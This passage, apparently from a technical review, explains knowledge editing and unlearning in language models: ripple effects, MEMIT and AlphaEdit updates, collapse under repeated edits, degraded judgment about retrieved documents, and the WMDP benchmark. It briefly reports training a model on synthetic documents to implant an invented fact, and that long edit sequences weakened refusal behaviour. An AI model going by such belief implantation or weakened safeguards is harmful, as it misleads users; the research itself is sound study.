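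0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.054

After an edit that raises Toronto to 95%, it should be

0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.666

| Claim about Ana | Before the edit | Toronto at 95% | Toronto certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in Toronto | 5% | 95% | 100% |
| She was born in North America | 5% | 95% | 100% |
| Her native language is English | 5.4% | 66.6% | 70% |
| She is 170 cm tall, as her medical record states | 99% | 99% | 99% |

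Suppose an edit changes the city in a woman's record. The continent follows from the city, so its probability must exactly match the city's. The probability that she natively speaks a given language should change by a definite amount, but not to certainty. Her height should stay the same because the record already establishes it.

These answers depend on what else the model has learned. If it had also been trained on an interview in which Ana called Portuguese her first language, 66.6% would be far too high for English. If it had no record of her height, the edit should shift its estimate slightly, because average heights differ between countries. A fixed list of unrelated properties would be wrong in both cases.

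### Testing a model against exact probabilities

Nobody knows all the numbers required to do such a calculation for real facts, so Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could compute every answer. They took entities and facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and imposed five dependencies between properties. For example, where people studied affects their occupation, and where they were born affects their citizenship.

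They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences from this world. The sentences were noisy, so the same person might appear with different occupations, but the most frequent answer was always the true one. Some sentences used "and", "or", "not", "is true" or "is false". The researchers trained a model with 83 million parameters from scratch on this text, and it memorized more than 90% of the 100,000 true facts.

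To find what a rational agent would conclude from the same text, they counted sentences. If n(o) sentences give the answer o for some subject and relation, then

P(o) = (1 + n(o)) / Σ (1 + n(o′))

where the sum covers all possible answers o′. Suppose there are only two schools, and eight sentences say that Arthur Green attended the first while one says that he attended the second. The second school gets a probability of 2/11, or about 18%. Hase and colleagues treat an edit as extra sentences. Adding 1,000 sentences for the second school raises its probability to 1,002/1,011, or about 99%. In an alternative version, they add only as many as it takes to reach 95%. They then calculate the probabilities of his possible occupations by summing over schools, as in Ana's case.

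They tested 5,000 edits, using a light form of fine-tuning that other researchers had found competitive with ROME. Accuracy in the table below is the share of questions on which the model agreed with the Bayesian answer. The error is the average distance between the model's probability and the Bayesian one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Fact tested | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error before | Error after |
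|---|---|---|---|---|
| *All edits* | | | | |
| The edited fact | 96% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| A possible downstream fact about the same subject | 93% | 76% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| The same relation for another subject | 92% | 91% | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| *Edits that should change a downstream answer* | | | | |
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| The downstream fact | 97% | 1% | 0.34 | 0.59 |

The edits almost always succeeded and did little harm to facts about other subjects. But when an edit should have changed a downstream answer, the model gave the new answer only 1% of the time. For example, one edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied. In this artificial world, that should have changed Coates's most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not give the new answer.

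The correct answer had changed, so the drop from 97% to 1% does not mean the model forgot 96% of these facts. The probabilities already differed noticeably from the Bayesian ones before any editing, so the edits caused only part of the error.

Logical consistency was also poor. After the edit about Coates, the model assigned a high probability to the new school but not to the statement that this fact "is true". Across all edits, the average mismatch of this kind rose from 0.40 to 0.52. Errors involving "and", "or" and "not" hardly changed, but the small model had apparently never learned what those words mean. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

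The result also depends on the design of the experiment's world, where a person's occupation depends only on where they studied, and each sentence about a person's occupation names one picked at random from those of everyone who went to the same school. A real biographer who found that a Hollywood producer had attended a different university would not conclude that the producer was a politician. Leaving the occupation unchanged was wrong by the experiment's standard, but it would often be right for a real person. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this kind of edit does not carry over to dependent facts, but weaker evidence about how often edits to real facts should change dependent facts.

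### Whether a model has beliefs to edit

Belief revision assumes an agent with beliefs, and a language model may not be one. It learns from text by many authors who disagree, so it may imitate whichever author suits the prompt. Hase and colleagues point out that an edit could then change what the model writes when it imitates one author but not another. Alternatively, a model might be more like a database, which does not aim to be consistent, and the people who maintain it would then be responsible for any contradictions.

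Training a model to give truthful answers pushes it toward a single, fairly coherent view, but nobody knows how far. Ordinary training also doesn't teach a model to revise its answers rationally, because the training text does not change while the model learns. A few extra training steps on "Beyoncé's latest album is" may change the next word without triggering any process that would update related facts. But researchers have found that models sometimes learn more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones during fine-tuning, which is some evidence that they can revise their answers rationally.

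The strength of a belief is hard to edit because a model could express it in more than one way. To express 80% confidence, it could give the answer *Cowboy Carter* a probability of 80%, or it could always answer "*Cowboy Carter*, I am 80% sure". An edit that raises the probability may leave the stated confidence unchanged.

When related answers fail to change after an edit, the editing method may be flawed, the model may be unable to keep its answers consistent, or it may be imitating its sources. A developer can require consistent answers without deciding whether the model has beliefs, but a better editing algorithm will only help with the first cause.

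### Editing events instead of isolated facts

Much of the ambiguity comes from writing an edit as a single fact with no explanation. Such an edit doesn't specify which old knowledge stays fixed. *EVEDIT* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) calls this fixed knowledge the deduction anchor, and defines the editing boundary as everything that follows logically from the anchor and the edit together.

Suppose an edit puts the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo. If the anchor, the set of old facts kept after the edit, is empty, we cannot conclude that the tower is now in Japan, because that requires the old fact that Tokyo is in Japan. If the anchor keeps every old fact that does not directly conflict with the edit, it includes both that Tokyo is in Japan and that the tower is in France, which contradict each other once the tower is in Tokyo. Liu and colleagues prove that keeping all of these facts leads to contradictions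 whenever an edit conflicts with some old knowledge but not all of it. They argue that RippleEdits implicitly assumes that all of them are kept.

They also found that telling models a city was near another city in a different country made the models less certain which country the first city was in.

Their remedy is to edit in an event that would make the new fact true. Instead of "The Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo", a developer might write that engineers dismantled the tower in Paris and rebuilt it in Tokyo. This makes clear that Tokyo has not moved, that the tower used to be in Paris, and that its original builders are the same. In the Obama and Trudeau case, a report that Trudeau had become an American citizen would settle which country the two men shared.

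To build a benchmark, Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 discard edits that could not happen in the future and write a description for each remaining edit. GPT-3.5 also wrote five questions per edit, including one that could not be answered from the description. The correct answer to that question is "I don't know", an option that most editing tests lack.

LLaMA2-7B-Chat generally answered with more certainty when given the event description than when given only the fact. Liu and colleagues also developed a method, Self-Edit, in which the model writes questions and answers about an event and is then trained on them. They report that it improved factual consistency by about 56% over existing approaches. *Event-level Knowledge Editing* (2024) similarly proposes using one event to update several facts at once.

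An event description narrows the range of reasonable answers, but the description itself has to be chosen. GPT-3.5 chose it in this benchmark, and a different description could have left different facts unchanged. Greater certainty about the answers also doesn't make them accurate.

Richer context can also make an edit spread too far. One method in *Believe It or Not* (2025) trains a model on synthetic news articles, textbooks and academic papers that all support an invented fact. Without extra precautions in training, the model tended to mention the invented fact when answering unrelated questions.

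### Predicting where an edit will spread

A clear boundary says which facts should change, but the model's weights determine which ones do. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, try to predict this from gradients. If g_x and g_y are the gradients that make facts x and y more likely, and an edit moves the weights a small distance η along g_x, the effect on y is roughly

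change in log P(y) ≈ η (g_x · g_y)

Facts whose gradients point in similar directions tend to change together. Qin and colleagues measure this similarity with GradSim, the cosine of the angle between two facts' gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Among facts that should change after an edit, GradSim had a correlation as high as 0.85 with how well the model updated them. They found no significant relationship for facts that should stay the same.

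Their main example changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from American to Syrian and exposes three kinds of failure:

- **Negation.** The model completes "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The original and negated statements have very similar gradients, so an edit that strengthens one also strengthens the other.
- **Too much spread.** Asked what language DiCaprio speaks, the model may answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic". The gradient for the wrong answer is closer to that of the edited fact than the gradient for the right answer is.
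- **Other languages.** An edit in English may not affect answers in Chinese. GradSim between the two languages was close to zero, even in a model built for both.

Qin and colleagues summarize these as failures of low similarity. That fits the third case, but in the first case the similarity is too high. GradSim indicates how closely two facts are tied in the weights, which may have nothing to do with how closely they are related logically.

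GradSim is also expensive, because a gradient has as many numbers as the weights it covers. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, propose a cheaper measure of entanglement called CLaRE. They run the model on two facts, take the activations h₁ and h₂ at the last word of each subject in one middle layer, and calculate

CLaRE = cos(h₁, h₂)

Researchers tested CLaRE on three models and five editing methods, with 1,000 pairs of facts per model. They edited one fact in each pair and measured how much the model's output changed for the other. CLaRE's rank correlation with the size of the change was between 0.70 and 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim. CLaRE was also 2.74 times faster on average.

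These correlations may be higher than a developer would see in practice, because Baser and colleagues picked pairs that covered a wide range of effects, which tends to raise a correlation. A second analysis in the same paper gives lower correlations for Llama 3, from about 0.62 to 0.71. Baser and colleagues also note that a correlation does not show that entanglement causes the spread.

The connections found between a model's facts often make little sense to a person. In GPT-J, the fact that Audrey Hepburn was buried in Tolochenaz was strongly entangled with more than 1,200 other facts in the collection studied. Testers who check only other facts about Hepburn would miss most of them. In one cluster of 1,149 facts, 87.9% of the strong connections were between facts about different subjects.

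Baser and colleagues suggest using such clusters to decide which facts to protect during an edit. That would help preserve unrelated facts, but CLaRE predicts only how much an answer will change, not whether it should. If someone edits Messi's team, his old league may be in the same cluster, and protecting the whole cluster would block a required change.

### Planning required changes and protection together

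In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) list, for each edit, nearby facts that should change and nearby facts that should stay the same. On average across five editing methods on GPT-J, edits correctly changed 62.5% of the facts that should change, but also disturbed 64.7% of those that should stay the same. AlphaEdit made more of the required changes than ROME did, but also more unwanted ones.

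Edits disturbed protected facts more often when the model represented those facts close to the edited fact or close to one another. Required changes were most successful when the facts' representations were a moderate distance apart. When facts were very close together but needed different new answers, updating one could interfere with updating another.

Their method, joint neighborhood optimization (JNO), plans all the required changes before altering any weights. It minimizes

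Σ −log P(oᵢ | vᵢ) + α Σ (1 + dᵢ) ‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σ sᵢⱼ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

Here kᵢ is the edited layer's input for fact i, W is the layer's current weights, and vᵢ is the layer's target output for that fact. The first term makes each new answer oᵢ likely. The second keeps the new outputs close to the old ones, and is stricter for facts that resemble something on the protected list, as measured by dᵢ. The third discourages very different outputs for facts with similar inputs, where sᵢⱼ is large. The numbers α and β set the balance between the terms. JNO does not make an edit if the target outputs produce too few of the intended answers.

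Huang and colleagues applied 839 RippleEdits requests to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in batches of ten. Applying many edits can damage a model's general abilities, so the resulting scores are not directly comparable with those for single edits.

| Test | AlphaEdit | JNO |
|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | 99.2% | 96.2% |
| Logical generalization | 60.5% | 72.1% |
| Reasoning with the edited fact | 43.2% | 58.2% |
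| Subject aliasing | 62.6% | 73.3% |
| Relation specificity | 55.7% | 72.4% |
| Other correct answers retained | 41.4% | 63.8% |

JNO rejected 3.7% of the edits, which explains most of its lower score on the edited facts. A version that accepted every edit still scored higher than AlphaEdit on all five ripple tests. When Huang and colleagues removed the second term, retention of other correct answers fell by 19.2 points. Removing the third term lowered the score by about 11 points on each test of required changes. Each of these terms therefore seems to have its intended effect.

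Huang and colleagues gave every method they compared a list of related facts to change and facts to protect, so these scores do not show that a model can work out the consequences of an edit for itself. They built the lists with logical rules like those behind RippleEdits. The lists may be one reason AlphaEdit scored 60.5% on logical generalization here and 21.0% in the SUIT comparison, where it received only the edit.

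In an audit of 200 RippleEdits requests, 92.5% of the lists contained only valid facts that did not conflict with one another. The remaining lists could lead an editor to make a mistake. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that a finite list cannot guarantee correct changes to facts outside it. They suggest a stricter test, in which researchers leave some facts that should change off the list and check whether the model updates those too.

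## How repeated edits damage abilities nobody meant to touch

No list of related facts can cover everything a model should keep, such as grammar, arithmetic or the habit of refusing dangerous requests. The most widely used editing methods instead try to keep the edited layer's output the same on a sample of ordinary text. This can work well for a few edits, but hundreds or thousands of them can leave a model unable to answer simple questions.

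Locate-then-edit methods, such as ROME, first choose a location in the model, often with causal tracing, and then calculate a change to the weights there.

### How MEMIT protects what a model already knows

Part of an MLP works roughly like a lookup table. Its input, called a key, represents a subject such as Michael Jordan. Its output, called a value, carries information about the subject, such as the fact that he plays basketball. If W is the layer's weight matrix, k the key and v the value, then Wk = v. To make the model say that Jordan plays baseball, an editing method computes a new value and changes W so that the same key produces it.

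Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which edits many facts at once. It looks for the change Δ that minimizes

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

K₁ holds the keys of the facts to edit, and V₁ the values they should produce. K₀ and V₀ hold the keys and values that the layer already stores. The first term is the error on the new facts, and the second is the error on the old ones. The solution is

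Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁ and C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ

Nobody has a list of all the keys that a trained model stores. But the formula needs only C₀, which summarizes how strongly the keys use each direction, and Meng and colleagues estimate it by running sampled text through the model:

C₀ = λ · (average of kkᵀ over the sample)

In MEMIT, the number λ sets how much weight old knowledge gets relative to new knowledge, and a typical value is 15,000. MEMIT therefore protects everything outside the edit using only a sample of text and this one number. Kinds of input that are rare in the sample get little protection, however much people value them.

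Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to put 10,000 facts into GPT-J in a single batch, spreading the change over six layers. The model then gave the right answer for 96.7% of the facts, and its accuracy on unrelated questions barely changed, from 27.0% to 26.6%. When they used ROME to add the same facts one at a time, the model gave the right answer for 21.0% of them, and its accuracy on unrelated questions fell to 0.9%. A model can keep its other abilities after a large number of edits, but much depends on how a developer applies them.

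### AlphaEdit and the keys outside its sample

MEMIT discourages changes to old knowledge but still allows them. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to rule them out. They collect the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in K₀, find the directions that these keys hardly use, and build a projection matrix P that keeps only those directions. Multiplying the update by P gives

ΔPK₀ = 0, and so (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ = V₀

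The layer's output for the sampled keys stays the same, whatever the edit. The full update is

Δ_AlphaEdit = R K₁ᵀ P (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

K_p holds the keys of earlier edits so that new edits disturb the earlier ones less. The identity matrix I comes from a penalty that keeps the update small.

In practice, the sampled keys use almost every direction at least slightly, so an exact version would leave no directions for edits. Fang and colleagues treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the keys use it, is at most 0.01. The equation ΔPK₀ = 0 therefore holds only approximately.

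A two-dimensional example shows how the projection affects keys outside the sample. Suppose the only sampled key is (1, 0), so P removes the first coordinate of any key and keeps the second. A developer wants to edit the key (0.8, 0.6) so that its value changes by r. After the projection, only the 0.6 remains, so the update has to multiply the second coordinate by r / 0.6, or about 1.67r.

| Key | Role | Change without protection | Change with the projection |
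|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | In the sample | 0.8r | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | Edited | r | r |
| (0, 1) | Not in the sample | 0.6r | 1.67r |

The middle column uses the smallest update that makes the edit. The projection fully protects the sampled key but nearly triples the disturbance to the unsampled key. AlphaEdit's penalty on large updates would shrink the last two changes, but their ratio would still be 1.67. MEMIT would make the same change as the projection here, because it can satisfy both of its objectives at once. The two methods make different changes when the sampled keys have some component in every direction, as they do in a real model.

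Entanglement makes this worse. If the edited key were closer to the protected one, at (0.96, 0.28), the unsampled key would change by 3.57 times the intended amount.

Real keys have thousands of dimensions, so the size of this effect has to be measured. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, using CounterFact, a benchmark of deliberately false facts. Its specificity score tests the same kind of fact about closely related subjects, whose answers should not change. Specificity fell from 89.5% to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and to 51.6% with MEMIT. AlphaEdit was clearly better, but its guarantee evidently did not cover many of these neighboring facts. On six tests of general language ability, the model edited with AlphaEdit stayed near its original scores through 3,000 edits.

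### Why models collapse after many edits

Facts change, so developers often have to use sequential editing, which applies edits one after another or in successive batches. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed most of AlphaEdit's published results and then continued to 10,000 edits. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and got worse after about 5,000.

**Rotating directions.** Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, explain such failures by splitting a weight matrix into simple parts:

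W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part of an MLP matrix reads the input along one direction v and writes to the output along another direction u, with strength σ. The researchers rebuilt Llama 3's MLP matrices from only the strongest parts, which made up 5% of the total strength. The model recovered about 62.6% of its original performance on general language tests. Random changes along these strong directions did far more harm than equally large changes along weak ones.

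Zhang and colleagues then made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds. The model's abilities deteriorated rapidly after round 10 and were almost gone by round 20. By then, the dominant directions had rotated nearly 90 degrees from the originals. This alone doesn't show that the rotation caused the collapse, and one measure of similarity dropped most sharply only around round 15, when the model was already failing.

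Their remedy, REVIVE, provides better evidence. It deletes the parts of each update that read from or write to the dominant directions. With REVIVE, MEMIT still had a success rate of 83.45% after 10,000 edits to Llama 3 on ZsRE, a question-answering benchmark on which MEMIT alone degrades quickly.

**Growing weights.** A second explanation concerns the norm of the weight matrix, which measures its overall size. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, show that for the simplest kind of update, the norm after edit n follows

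‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

The new values tend to be longer than the old ones, so the weights grow. Larger weights then make the method calculate even longer values for the next edit, so the growth becomes roughly exponential. If each edit added 0.1% to the squared norm (an invented figure), the squared norm would be 2.7 times its original size after 1,000 edits and about 55 times after 4,000.

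Their fix is to rescale every new value before writing it into the weights:

v_new ← τ · v_new / ‖v_new‖

Here τ is a typical length for new values, measured beforehand through trial edits to the original model. This norm anchor takes one line of code. With it, Llama 3 still favored the new answer in 98.0% of cases after all 20,877 CounterFact edits, made one at a time. Most of its scores on language tests stayed steady, though its ability to recognize paraphrases declined noticeably. Models edited with earlier locate-then-edit methods had lost nearly all of these abilities by about 4,000 edits.

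How much norm anchors help depends on the editing method they are added to. They delayed AlphaEdit's collapse from about 4,000 edits to beyond 21,000, but MEMIT's only from 400 to 1,500, so growing weights are probably not MEMIT's only problem. Anchored edits also considerably damaged neighboring facts, with specificity falling from 89.8% to 60.4%.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, ask why 10,000 edits made in one batch do so much less harm than 10,000 made one after another. On Llama 3, sequential MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 edits, while batch editing still worked at 10,000. A batch method calculates the whole change from the original weights, whereas a sequential method calculates each change from weights that earlier edits have already altered.

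The paper proves limits on how large the norm of the weights can become, assuming that the keys and the requested changes stay below a fixed size. The norm can grow in proportion to the number of edits with methods that ignore earlier edits, such as MEMIT, but at most with the logarithm of that number with methods that take earlier keys into account, such as AlphaEdit. With the paper's own method, the norm stays below a fixed limit, because the weights after each edit are the same as if all the edits so far had been made in a single batch.

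These limits and the exponential growth that Liu, Zhu and colleagues found depend on different assumptions. Exponential growth begins when the requested changes get larger along with the weights, which *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* acknowledges can happen as a model nears collapse.

With the batch-equivalent method, Qwen3-8B had a success rate of 91.3% after 10,000 single edits. Its MMLU score fell from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits to 70.5% after 10,000. Its locality score on CounterFact was low throughout, falling from 11.3% to 8.8% over the same span. The method also matches batch editing exactly only if the edits to one layer do not affect the targets for the next, and in MEMIT they normally do.

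The same paper tested four methods that trim each update after calculating it, and these methods delayed collapse by only a few hundred edits. The paper did not test REVIVE, which also trims updates. Zhang and colleagues tested REVIVE with edits made in batches of 100 instead of one at a time.

Another approach is to change fewer layers. *HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a controller to choose which layers to change for each edit. This method improved on a strong existing one by an average of 8.48% while changing half as many layers.

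### Why results for the same method conflict

The published results for AlphaEdit seem at first to conflict. The worst come from Anand (2026), who found in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* that 1,000 edits could reduce a model's MMLU accuracy to chance.

| Study | Model | Edits per update | Result with AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 100 | General abilities held through 3,000 edits |
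| Suresh and Hariharan | Several | 100 | Stable to 3,000 edits, worse after about 5,000 |
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 1 | Collapse at about 4,000 edits |
| *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* | Llama 3 8B | 1 | Failure after about 2,000 edits |
| Anand | Qwen2.5-7B | 50 to 200 | MMLU between 0.2275 and 0.5750 after 1,000 edits, down from 0.6275 |

Some of the disagreement comes from counting edits instead of updates. Making 3,000 edits in batches of 100 changes the weights 30 times, while making them one at a time changes the weights 3,000 times. Anand got an MMLU score of 0.2275 with batches of 50 and 0.5750 with batches of 200.

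The order of the edits matters too. When Anand applied the same 1,000 edits in three different orders, the model scored 0.2750, 0.2450 and 0.5175. Guessing would give 0.25, so two of the orders reduced the model to about chance level, while the third degraded it less. Testing a method with only one order could easily lead to the wrong conclusion about it.

Anand also estimated the statistics for old knowledge from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have weakened AlphaEdit's protection. Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit's advantage did not carry over evenly to newer models, and they attribute this to the method's assumptions about how a model's layers are built.

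The choice of test can completely hide a collapse. Liu, Zhu and colleagues report that AlphaEdit still had a success rate of 84.6% on Qwen2.5 after all 20,877 CounterFact edits. This need not conflict with Anand's result, because the success rate measures whether the edits took hold. They also report that Qwen2.5's general language ability declined much as Llama 3's did, and Llama 3 lost nearly all of it within a few thousand AlphaEdit edits.

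MEMIT's results vary just as much. In *Beyond Memorization*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) used it to edit medical facts, and within 50 edits two Llama models scored 0% on school mathematics problems and produced strings of random punctuation. Anand's Qwen model still scored 0.6050 on MMLU after 1,000 edits. Chen and colleagues mostly taught the models explanations instead of short answers, but short answers led to the same collapse, so the longer texts cannot be the main reason for it.

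### Trusting the wrong documents after a thousand edits

Many chatbots search for documents and add them to the prompt before they answer. When a document contradicts what the model learned in training, the model has to favor one or the other. Anand tested whether editing changes how well a model handles such conflicts over facts nobody edited.

In the main experiment, Anand made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and then tested it on 174 facts about other subjects. The original model had answered all 174 confidently and correctly. For each fact, Anand wrote four passages. One agreed with the model's answer, and the other three gave a different answer: one as a genuine update, one as a plain false claim, and one as a false claim with an unsupported appeal to authority.

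The measure compares the probabilities of the two answers:

M = log P(the passage's alternative answer) − log P(the remembered answer)

A large positive M means the model strongly favors the alternative, and a large negative M means it strongly favors its memory. The question and passage are the same before and after editing, so any change in M comes from the edits.

Most of the damage did not show up in the averages. In a pilot, scores rose for some facts and fell for others, which partly canceled out, while the spread of the scores shrank by more than half. The model had begun to treat different cases more alike. But a narrower spread is harmless if the model is still most confident when it is right, so Anand also measured the area under the risk-coverage curve.

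This curve shows the error rate among the model's most confident decisions as less confident ones are added. The area under it is roughly the average of these error rates. Suppose a model makes four decisions and gets one wrong. If the mistake is its least confident decision, the error rates are 0%, 0%, 0% and 25%, and the average is about 6%. If the mistake is its most confident decision, they are 100%, 50%, 33% and 25%, and the average is about 52%. The model is right 75% of the time in both cases, but only in the first could a developer avoid the mistake by having the model decline to answer when unsure.

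Anand compared several editing methods with random noise added to the same layers. LoRA fine-tunes a model by learning a small addition to its weights. The "gentle" version used cautious settings.

| Change to the model | MMLU | Perplexity | Increase in area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6275 | 9.80 | 0 |
| Noise as large as an edit | 0.6250 | 9.90 | 0.005 |
| Gentle LoRA | 0.6275 | 28.96 | 0.107 |
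| MEMIT | 0.6050 | 11.49 | 0.102 |
| Much stronger noise | 0.3725 | 25.97 | 0.088 |

Gentle LoRA did not change the MMLU score, but it increased the area about twenty times as much as noise of matching size did. Anand reports that the error rate for the most confident quarter of decisions rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. Gentle LoRA made the model more likely to stick to its remembered answers, while MEMIT made it more likely to accept what it was told, and both harmed its judgment about equally.

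An edit may do more general harm than noise of the same size, so Anand also tried noise at five strengths to rule out general damage as the explanation. Even the strongest noise, which cut the MMLU score to 0.3725, raised the area less than MEMIT did.

This evidence is better for MEMIT than for gentle LoRA. Gentle LoRA nearly tripled the model's perplexity, meaning the model became much worse at predicting text. Noise that raised perplexity almost as much increased the area by 0.088, compared with 0.107 for gentle LoRA. General damage might therefore account for most of gentle LoRA's effect, whereas MEMIT did similar harm with only a small rise in perplexity. All of Anand's MMLU scores are multiples of 0.0025, which suggests that the test had 400 questions, too few for the unchanged score to rule out a loss of a point or two.

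In another control, Anand shuffled the new answers so that each edited fact received one meant for a different fact. After 100 edits with a more aggressive LoRA, the shuffled answers reduced the spread as much as the real edits did. Anand concluded that this effect came from fine-tuning in general and dropped aggressive LoRA from the main results. At 1,000 edits, the shuffled answers damaged the model so badly that the control was no longer informative. Anand did not run this control with gentle LoRA, so it is unclear whether the same explanation applies there.

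MEMIT altered five layers. Leaving out any one layer's change undid only about half of the effect on the spread. Applying any one layer's change alone had almost no effect, so a developer who checked the layers one at a time in this way would have found nothing wrong.

Anand then tested the edited models with a working search system that returned a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one for every question. The original model answered 59.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 47.1% after gentle LoRA and 45.4% after MEMIT. True and false documents are seldom so evenly matched in real search results, so the loss in ordinary use would probably be smaller.

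The size of the effect is uncertain. On Mistral-7B, gentle LoRA raised the area by 0.047, 0.090 or 0.149 depending only on the order of the edits. The measure poorly predicted which individual answers would go wrong after MEMIT. Because CounterFact's edits are deliberately false, the main experiment does not show whether a thousand true corrections would do as much harm.

### What standard editing scores miss

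Editing papers usually report whether the new answer takes hold (edit success), whether it survives rewording, and whether unrelated answers stay the same (locality). Anand ran five combinations of model and method, using published settings for MEMIT and AlphaEdit. In three of them, the model fell to chance on MMLU after 1,000 edits, while edit success stayed at 1.00 and locality looked normal. The three were AlphaEdit on Qwen, MEMIT on Mistral, and an aggressive LoRA configuration on Mistral.

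On CounterFact, an edit succeeds if the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one, even if it would never produce either, so a model that ranked the two at random would score about 50%. After 20,877 MEMIT edits, Llama 3 scored 51.0% for edit success and 49.1% for specificity on CounterFact, which might pass for a mediocre result. On ZsRE, where a model has to generate the answer itself, MEMIT's success rate after a similar number of edits was under 1%.

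A general exam would reveal a collapse like that, but not every loss. Chen and colleagues found that after 100 medical edits with AlphaEdit, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU's medical subjects fell by 28.3%, while its score on school mathematics rose slightly, from 81.9% to 83.6%. The damage was greatest in the field the edits were meant to improve. Suresh and Hariharan found that long runs of edits also weakened models' refusal behavior, which neither an edit score nor a knowledge exam measures.

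If an edited model will read search results, its developer should also test it before and after editing on documents that contradict each other. The developer should then repeat the comparison with the edits applied in several different orders.

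## What unlearning removes along with its target

MEMIT and AlphaEdit use a sample of ordinary text to protect a model's existing knowledge, and unlearning methods use a retain set in much the same way. But unlearning often has a much larger target than editing. A developer who wants a model to be useless for making biological weapons has no list of facts to replace. The forget set usually consists of scientific papers on dangerous subjects, which also contain much ordinary biology.

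### Three common objectives

The simplest unlearning objective is gradient ascent with a retain term, which minimizes

E_R(θ) − λ E_F(θ)

E_R and E_F are the model's prediction errors on the retain and forget sets, and λ sets the balance between them. The minus sign makes training raise the error on the forget set. That error has no upper limit, so training keeps raising it long after the model has forgotten the target, and this may ruin the model's ability to produce language.

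Negative preference optimization (NPO) slows down as it succeeds. For each forget passage, let r be its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original model. NPO minimizes the average of

(2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where β controls how soon the slowdown starts. Each passage then pushes on the weights 2r^β / (1 + r^β) times as hard as it would under gradient ascent. At the start, r is 1 and the two methods push equally hard. If β is 1, the push drops to 0.18 of its original strength once the passage is a tenth as likely, and to 0.02 once it is a hundredth as likely. Developers usually add a retain term to NPO as well.

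RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on activations instead of probabilities. At one chosen layer, it minimizes

‖h_F − c·u‖² + α ‖h_R − h_R⁰‖²

Here h_F and h_R are the model's activations on forget and retain text, and h_R⁰ are the original model's activations on the same retain text. The first term pushes activations on forget text toward a random direction u with strength c, which scrambles the input to later layers. The second term keeps activations on retain text close to their original values.

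None of these objectives measures what happens to text outside both sets. Suppose g_F and g_R are the gradients that make forget text and retain text more likely. A small step of gradient ascent with a retain term, of size η, changes any other text y by about

change in log P(y) ≈ η (g_R · g_y − λ g_F · g_y)

An introductory virology textbook might have an overlap of 0.6 with the forget set and 0.1 with a retain set of general encyclopedia articles (both figures are invented). With λ at 1, the textbook's log-probability falls by 0.5η, and no term in the objective measures this drop. Adding virology textbooks to the retain set would increase the overlap with that set and could cancel the drop. The songs nobody had complained about in the CleanSlate tests were unprotected in the same way.

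### Where WMDP draws the line in biology

The best-known test of unlearning for hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had experts write multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. An early version has 4,157 questions, and the published version has 3,668.

The questions in the WMDP benchmark are proxies, because a public exam on how to make a weapon would itself be dangerous. Li and colleagues sort biological knowledge into three levels. The lowest is general biology, such as the role of mitochondria, which a model should keep. The highest is knowledge of how to make weapons, which the benchmark leaves out. The questions come from the middle level, which includes expert virology, and test knowledge that is a precursor, neighbor or component of the most dangerous kind. Someone who uses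 WMDP to guide unlearning therefore deliberately removes some knowledge that is not a weapon recipe, hoping to remove the ability to build weapons as well.

The boundary between the lower two levels depends on judgments about who needs which knowledge. Research on viral vectors, which carry genes into cells, is valuable for gene therapy, but 345 of the early version's 1,520 biology questions were about it because the team thought that giving the general public this information would do little good and could do harm. They mostly left out defensive knowledge such as biosafety protocols. For chemistry, they were unsure that the benefits of unlearning outweighed the loss of general ability, so they published the questions but did not try to remove the knowledge.

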